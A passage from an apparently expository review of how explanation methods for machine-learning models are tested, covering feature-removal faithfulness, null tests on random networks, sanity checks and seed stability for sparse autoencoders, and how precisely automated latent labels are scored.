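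The fourth row needs the same caution. When SHAP picked out different top features for two models, which happened in 10% to 12% of comparisons, the models' responses usually did not match that difference. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than from the models. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature, which left almost no differences to test. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether that feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models.

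The gap between the housing and wine results is consistent with a broader benchmark. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored LIME, KernelSHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets, separating the cases that every model got right from those that every model got wrong. Explanation quality depended mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. It did not always follow prediction accuracy, so LIME or SHAP may describe an accurate model poorly.

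### The objection that removal creates unnatural inputs

Removing a feature creates an artificial input that may be impossible in practice. The bank in the example has never had an applicant with only a steady income or only a clean record, yet four of the seven rows in the scoring table depend on the model's score for such an applicant. Similarly, a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data of a network trained only on whole photographs. If the score falls, the removed feature may have been important, or the network may just be handling an unfamiliar image badly.

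Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images.

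That result is the argument for retraining. Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test methods that calculate how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, along with versions that average many such calculations. The basic methods identified important pixels no better than random choice, and only two of the averaging versions clearly did better. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered image datasets and trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level. A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a new model rather than the one that needs explaining. If the bank deletes A from all its past records and retrains, the new model can use B instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then treat A as unimportant, even if the original model used only A. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may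 not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they recommended testing at several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data illustrates the difference. They generated examples with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Deleting inputs in that order without retraining quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative inputs. They considered this a success for ROAR, and it is one if the goal is to find information in the data. But the 12 uninformative inputs share a source of noise with the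 other four, so a linear model benefits from giving them weight and subtracting the noise. The test without retraining correctly showed that the model used these inputs.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining also introduces new clues, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further flaw by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, not the model, so it cannot add information about the model and may destroy some. It should not improve the score on a good test. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. On ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently, the counts were 78 and 76.

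The likely reason is the shape of the removed regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model. Scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information, while a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. Blurring a map makes the removed regions more like rectangles, so a method can rank higher on ROAR just by producing smoother maps.

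The other reply to the objection keeps the model and improves the replacement values. Instead of an average or a zero, the software can draw values that are likely given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many. In practice, the estimate takes a second model, whose mistakes affect the score. Realistic replacements also change what the score means. In the loan records, where A and B always occur together, a realistic replacement for a missing A is a copy of B, so removing A alone has no effect.

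Simpler ways of making altered records realistic help only partly. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested several ways of generating altered records, including census records. Sampling each feature independently produced many improbable combinations when the features were strongly correlated. Preserving the correlations reduced the problem, but the software still generated negative values for quantities that cannot be negative.

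When the rules of a domain are known, software can enforce them. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied models that detect attacks in network traffic. In a valid traffic record, for example, a maximum cannot be lower than the corresponding mean. The researchers changed how LIME generates its altered copies and repaired any that broke such rules. They then scored the explanations by replacing top-ranked features with averages and correlating the effects with the attributions. The sign of LIME's score flipped in 5 of 12 comparisons, and its average score for the neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

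El-Mahmoud and colleagues made matching changes to three other methods. SHAP stayed first, scoring 0.63 before and 0.62 after, while two methods based on the network's internals swapped second and third. LIME's lower score does not prove that the repaired version is worse, because that version also uses a new sampling method and the averages used in the scoring can themselves break the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that two models can agree on every valid record and still get different faithfulness scores if the metric runs them on invalid ones. They conclude that the replacement values are part of a metric's definition, and that researchers should choose them as deliberately as the formula.

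*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* argues, however, that an improbable or impossible input does not by itself make an explanation inaccurate, and that the inputs should suit the question. A lender explaining why it refused a loan has little use for applicants who could not exist, but a security team that wants to know how its detector handles malformed traffic needs the records that a rule-based repair would remove.

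## Null tests and stability: whether the method finds patterns that are not there

The metrics so far compare an explanation with the model it describes. A null test is a more basic check of whether the method would give much the same explanation if there were nothing to find. Researchers run the method in such a case and see whether its scores fall.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null test comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They analysed the scan with a method common at the time, which showed an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

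A scan of this type divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically about 130,000, and the analysis tests each one separately. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold that noise passes once in a thousand tests, so noise alone would make about 130 voxels look active. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Of 260 such studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 had not made the correction.

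A positive result from the uncorrected brain imaging analysis is weak evidence, because the same analysis gives positive results for a dead salmon. This doesn't prove that brain imaging fails on living people.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. They found statistically significant correlations when they did not correct for the number of tests. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, also did better than chance.

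Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these. Probes can be harder to deal with because their accuracy may be real. Even a random network turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "dreadful". The information was already in the text, and the random layers preserved it.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a method's score with its scores on random networks, instead of with chance. If the method scores T on the trained model, they run it on B copies with random weights and calculate

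p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained model. If 4 of 100 random copies do, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

Many apparent findings weaken under this test. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Méloux and colleagues also probed Pythia-160M, another small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors that enter its first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The later trained layers clearly beat random ones, though, so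 the network had added some information about location.

They conclude more broadly that an explanation is a statistical estimate. An explanation method estimates something about a model from a limited number of runs, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample of voters. Researchers should therefore state exactly what they are estimating and how much the result might vary.

Some of the uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data. The paper's smallest example resembles the "A or B" loan model: two internal nodes copy an input of 0 or 1, and either node is enough for an output of 1. However many inputs researchers try, "the first node produces the output" and "the second node produces the output" fit equally well. They can settle the question by forcing either node to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes in both cases, so both nodes have an effect. Méloux and colleagues argue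 that without such an experiment, researchers should report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method happened to return.

### Saliency maps on random networks

Null tests of explanation methods go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map shows an attribution for an image as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. The paper tested methods that calculate these maps from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

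One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new explanation maps with the original. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network to memorise them. Neither altered network has learned the real connection between images and labels, so a map that reflects this connection should change.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed the weight test, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps look convincing because they trace the object's outlines, but an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

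Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image, gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers, the outline of a bird stayed visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the prediction changed almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and the baseline image, which is often black. If the input is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, that difference is zero everywhere outside the digit, so the map shows a digit whatever the weights are.

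Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, left out this multiplication, and the maps of an image classifier then did change with the weights. So did the maps from DeepLift SHAP and Gradient SHAP, two versions of SHAP that use a network's internals. On a text classifier, Integrated Gradients passed with or without the multiplication, because a word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and the pattern left by the multiplication mostly cancels out in that sum.

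LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so they can't fail the way Guided Backprop did. If randomizing the weights changes how the outputs respond to the inputs, the attributions change too. If a model returns the same score for every input, every feature gets an attribution of zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what the test proves, arguing that the images were too simple. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map highlights the digit for a trained network and quite possibly for a random one too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ, for example by pairing a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon and letting only the espresso determine the label. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test because it highlighted the espresso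 for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that a method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score. This is because the test rewards methods whose maps after randomization are unlike the originals, and random noise is about as unlike the original as a map can be. They also point out that randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization.

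Binder and colleagues then scored the methods by blurring patches of each image and recording the change in the output. Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomization test. Blurred patches have the same problem as other unnatural inputs, so this result doesn't show which method is more faithful. But it is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The randomization test is better for ruling out a particular use of a method. If a method's maps stay the same when the right answer has changed, it can't help anyone debug that model.

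### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A larger language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. They scored each label by how well it predicted where its latent fired.

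Heap and colleagues found that label scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model. As a control, they replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise in the trained model, and label scores fell close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

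The labels on random networks can be accurate. If a latent fires only on the word "Tuesday", then "the word Tuesday" is an excellent label. Text contains many distinct words that each appear rarely, and random layers seem to preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to pick it out. Heap and colleagues use toy models to argue that random layers may even add to this structure, though they leave open which effect matters more. In either case, labels can score highly even when the network has learned nothing.

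Heap and colleagues found that another measurement, the entropy of the tokens on which each latent fired, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models it rose in the later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract things, whereas in random models latents mostly fired on one token or a few.

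### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the encoder, which sets how strongly each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move only a limited distance. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
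- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts the thresholds at which latents fire, and the directions.

If the usual benchmarks measure what an SAE has learned, fully trained SAEs should beat all three easily. Korznikov and colleagues ran the main comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

One benchmark measures how accurately labels predict which texts make a latent fire. Another, sparse probing, finds the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as a review's sentiment or a person's profession, and measures how accurately that latent alone identifies it. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact. For example, it swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages success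 at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

The baselines came close on all of them. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The last two baseline scores come from different baselines, however, as the full results for one SAE design show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
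|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column, but on sparse probing, where random guessing scores 0.50, the frozen decoder achieves most of the trained SAE's improvement over chance with meaningless directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary is partly responsible, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will track any given concept by chance. Some voxels in the salmon scan appeared active for the same reason.

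Nobody knows the true directions in Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations whose directions were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

When all directions were equally common, a design called TopK, which allows exactly 20 latents to fire at a time, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common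 ones.

The frequencies in this version help to explain the result. The most common directions appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. The most common 9% of directions account for roughly 59% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct most of its input while missing nearly all the rare directions. This matters when the goal is to find something unusual in a model, such as a latent for deception.

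### What defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. A defender of SAEs could also point out that the baselines are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, training still adjusts when each latent fires, and label scores and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire. The frozen-encoder baseline, which does randomize when latents fire, had the lowest probing score, and only about 30% of its latents got label scores above 0.7.

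The soft-frozen decoder can still learn substantially different directions while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting directions. A direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a similarity of nearly 0.6 with a concept and stay within the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves only about 0.31 for the learned part, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With fully frozen directions it was 0.55, so learned directions do seem to matter for editing.

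The averages also obscure some real gaps. Across two models, three layers and several kinds of baseline, fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs of each. On a later layer of Gemma, one fully trained design scored 0.81 on probing, compared with 0.74 for its best baseline. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

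These are good arguments that an SAE learns something in training. But the benchmark scores are still weak evidence that it has found the model's own directions, because a score of 0.72 means much less when random directions score 0.69. Researchers would need to report the gap between an SAE and its frozen baselines, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

The synthetic test is harder for defenders of SAEs to dismiss, because its activations exactly follow the assumption behind SAEs. Defenders can still object that real concepts occur together in patterns, while the test's directions appear independently. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a more realistic test should only be harder. They also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark with correlated directions, where TopK again recovered directions best and the others did poorly. But TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models,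 since its frozen versions were also competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma.

### Stability between runs

A null test changes the thing under study and checks that the explanation changes. A stability test reruns the method on the same model and input with different random choices and checks that the explanation stays the same. For example, LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, and an SAE starts training from random weights that depend on a number called the seed.

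The loan model from the earlier sections illustrates how much LIME can vary. Suppose LIME samples altered copies of the applicant's file, switching each input off half the time, instead of using all eight combinations. A's coefficient then varies around 0.62 with a standard deviation of about 0.174/√n, where n is the number of copies. That is 0.017 for 100 copies and 0.0025 for 5,000. B's coefficient of 0.32 varies by the same amount, so A will practically always rank first. In a long text, where dozens of words may have nearly equal coefficients, variation of this size could easily change which words make the top ten.

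More computing largely removes the variation between runs. With its settings fixed, LIME's regression has one best answer, and runs converge on it as the number of copies grows. TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so it returns the same values every time.

SAEs, by contrast, can learn substantially different features when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

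Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap but larger dictionaries reduced it, so greater scale doesn't reliably increase overlap. The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE, had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

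Latents that appear in only one SAE can still have accurate labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE fired on letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could have concluded that the model has no direction for these citations.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to the training objective, which has many good solutions. The seed affects which one training reaches. Their figures aren't on the same scale as LIME's, because theirs are shares of latents and LIME's are spreads in a coefficient. More importantly, LIME's runs converge on a single answer, while SAEs may not have one.

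Later work makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and matched only the decoder directions.

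The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both. Labels for unstable latents tended to describe spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

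The unstable latents were more consistent as a group than individually. For example, one SAE might have latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently. This suggests that the region is fairly stable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to label or steer a single latent within it.

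### Why a stable method can still be wrong

In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same when the model's weights changed, although they should have changed too. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good, since a method that gave every loan applicant the same attribution would be even more stable.

A stable explanation can also result from a bad choice of settings. With enough copies, every LIME run on the loan model gives A a coefficient of 0.62 because of the closeness weights, but every run would give 0.5 if all copies had equal weight. TreeSHAP repeats its values exactly, but a different set of background records can produce different values that are just as repeatable. Developers can even design models so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of them.

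Agreement between SAEs can also come from how they were set up. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the result probably depended on the shared seed.

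## Specificity: whether the explanation picks out one thing

Even a latent that turns up in every training run can have a label that is far broader or narrower than what it responds to. A labelled latent has descriptive specificity if it fires only on what its label names, and interventional specificity if changing it alters the intended behaviour and nothing else. A similar requirement for LIME and SHAP, which have no latents, is that the attribution should change when the user wants to explain a different output, such as "dog" instead of "cat" for a photograph of both.

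### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose the word "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens of text, 10 of them after "don't" or "can't", and a latent fires only on those 10. (The research group EleutherAI used a nearly identical latent to explain label scoring in 2024.) Someone who glances at a few of the 10 passages might label the latent "fires on 'stop'".

Recall and precision measure how well this label predicts when the latent fires. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label. All 10 do, so recall is 1.0. Precision is the share of places fitting the label where the latent fires. It fires in 10 out of 100, so precision is 0.10 and the label is too broad. A label can also be too narrow. If only 6 of the 10 firings follow "don't", the label "fires on 'stop' after 'don't'" has a recall of 0.6, even if its precision is 1.0.

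Precision and recall swap values when researchers judge the latent instead of the label. A latent that fires only on the word "stop" but misses 90 of its 100 occurrences has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.10 as a detector of that word. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the terms this way, scoring each latent as a detector of a known concept in artificial data. Templeton and colleagues call the latent's precision its specificity and its recall its sensitivity. A latent can therefore have perfect specificity even when its label is ten times too broad. The simplest convention is to use "precision" and "recall" for labels, and "specificity" and "sensitivity" for latents.

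Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on the misspelling "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so the label "typos" was too broad. "Typos in code" was too narrow, because the latent also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but they had not shown that it covers all of them, and they suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

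### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Dictionaries commonly have tens of thousands of latents, too many to test by hand, so language models write and score most labels. The labelling model receives passages in which the tokens that activated the latent are marked. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) instructs the model to write a concise description and not to list possible interpretations. EleutherAI found that labels based only on the most strongly activating examples were too narrow and scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole range of activations.

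A scoring model then tests the label on new text. In simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, the model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. EleutherAI's simulation prompts took about 24,000 tokens for every five passages, compared with under 800 for detection or fuzzing.

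In detection, the scoring model uses a latent's label to predict which whole passages make the latent fire. EleutherAI took the passages on which a latent fired, sorted them into ten groups by how strongly it fired, and drew five from each group. It added 20 random passages on which the latent did not fire, then showed the model the passages in random mixes of five.

In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the label describes those tokens. EleutherAI used 70 passages per latent. In 50, the marked tokens were the ones that made the latent fire, and in 20 they were other tokens chosen at random.

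Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracies. For detection, this is the average of the accuracy on firing passages and the accuracy on silent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

A model that follows the label "stop" will accept every passage on which the example latent fires, so the label's score depends on which silent passages are used. If each passage has 32 tokens, the other 90 uses of "stop" appear in about 0.3% of the silent passages, and a random draw of 20 contains none of them about 94% of the time. The label therefore scores about 100%. If every silent passage contains one of the other uses of "stop", the model wrongly accepts them all and the label scores 50%.

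| Label | Recall | Precision | Score with random silent passages | Score with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.10 | about 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Simulation has the same weakness. Predictions based on the label "stop" would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the latent over the full million tokens, but close to 1 in a test set made up of passages where the latent fires and a few random ones.

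Someone who picked labels by their scores on random passages would choose "stop" over "stop after 'don't'". Which label is the worse mistake depends on how people use it. An engineer who relies on the broad label to find every "stop" with the latent will miss 90% of them. With the narrow label, the engineer would be wrong about only four firings, but would not know that the latent also responds to "can't stop".

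Some researchers try to prevent broad labels through the prompt. *SAEVerbalizer* instructs the judging model to be conservative about vague labels such as "things" or "important words". This should remove the vaguest labels, but "stop" isn't vague and would probably pass.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores on real latents of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, with more specific latents tending to score higher. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgements matched human ones 97.3% of the time, although the correlation between them was a more modest 0.74. This is good evidence that people would give similar scores on the same passages, but if the passages where a latent is inactive are too easy to rule out, people will overrate a broad label too.

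Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used such scores in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to choose latents with readable labels for a detector of AI-written text. A scoring model used each label to predict how strongly its latent fired on a document, and they kept only latents whose predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation above 0.7. This cut-off removes labels that predict nothing, but an overly broad label can still pass if the test documents contain few of the cases it wrongly includes.

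### Harder silent passages

A better test uses passages where the latent does not fire but which resemble those where it does. EleutherAI proposed using passages where neighbouring latents fire, meaning latents with similar directions, but left its early results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for latents that fire together.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of test on 100 random latents in each of eight language models. They measured how often the scoring model rated a passage on which the latent fired above one on which it did not. Guessing would achieve this half the time. When the non-firing passages were chosen at random, the average for each language model was between 0.70 and 0.83. When they were harder passages, on which a latent with a similar direction fired, the average was between 0.64 and 0.71,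 so the labels lost between a fifth and a half of their advantage over guessing.

A low score on this test can come from a flaw in the dictionary rather than in the label. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", where two latents divide a subject between them arbitrarily. For example, each might fire on its own set of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets. No short label could then separate the two latents.

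EleutherAI also tried generation scoring, in which a language model writes ten passages that fit the label and the score is the number that make the latent fire. For a significant fraction of labels, none of the passages did. This test catches labels that are too broad, since a model told to write sentences with "stop" will mostly write ones that don't make the example latent fire. However, it misses labels that are too narrow. If the label is "don't stop", every sentence that fits it makes the latent fire, so leaving out "can't" doesn't lower the score.

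Silent passages can also be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled latents. In tests of 500 GPT-2 latents, the software had put an average of 3.6 marks on silent passages and 1.9 on firing ones. A rule that counted the marks without using the label had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models that read the labels scored 0.838. That rule required the number of marks on silent passages as an input. A second rule, which used only the marks, scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

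Chen then rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scoring models, barely moved from its score of 0.861. That model had apparently not been exploiting the marks. Chen did not find that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong, but the check on rankings covered only 49 latents and missed a shortcut that Chen had planted.

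Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the label. Another useful control is to give the scoring model the wrong latent's label. In one simulation test on fresh text, Chen's scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The difference between these two scores is much better evidence about the labels than the 0.331 alone.

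### Strong and weak activations

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity from the latent's side. They gave Claude 3 Opus passages on which a latent fired and had it rate how well the label fitted the highlighted text:

- 0: the label is completely irrelevant to the passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words around it.
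- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, but the ratings fell as activations got weaker. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A separate comparison found that randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

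Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the fall. A weak activation may mean that the model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the text is only loosely related to it. In either case, weak activations would still carry information. But the SAE may have failed to separate concepts cleanly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only when the activation is weak.

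A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. By Anthropic's own rubric, the Golden Gate Bridge latent typically fires on content irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Similarly, shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" latent fired would cause many false alarms, because that latent also fires on text without errors. A higher threshold would miss some real errors.

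One reply to the post proposes weighting each firing by its strength. Suppose a latent fires 90 times with strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 times with strength 20 on the bridge. A bridge label then fits only 10% of firings but 69% of the total activation. Templeton and colleagues similarly argue that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting the weakest ones to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. The reply's writer conceded that weak activations also matter to the model's output, so a label that ignores them leaves part of the latent's effect unexplained.

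The criticism is more serious for monitoring than for steering. A researcher who steers a model sets the latent's strength and can choose a level where the label fits. Someone monitoring a model can't choose the strength, so they need to know the range over which the label holds, and the label alone doesn't include that information.

### Scoring latents without labels

A low label score can mean that the latent responds to unrelated things, or that the language model wrote a poor label for a clear latent. To separate these cases, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without using labels. In their intruder test, a person or model sees four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it does not, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

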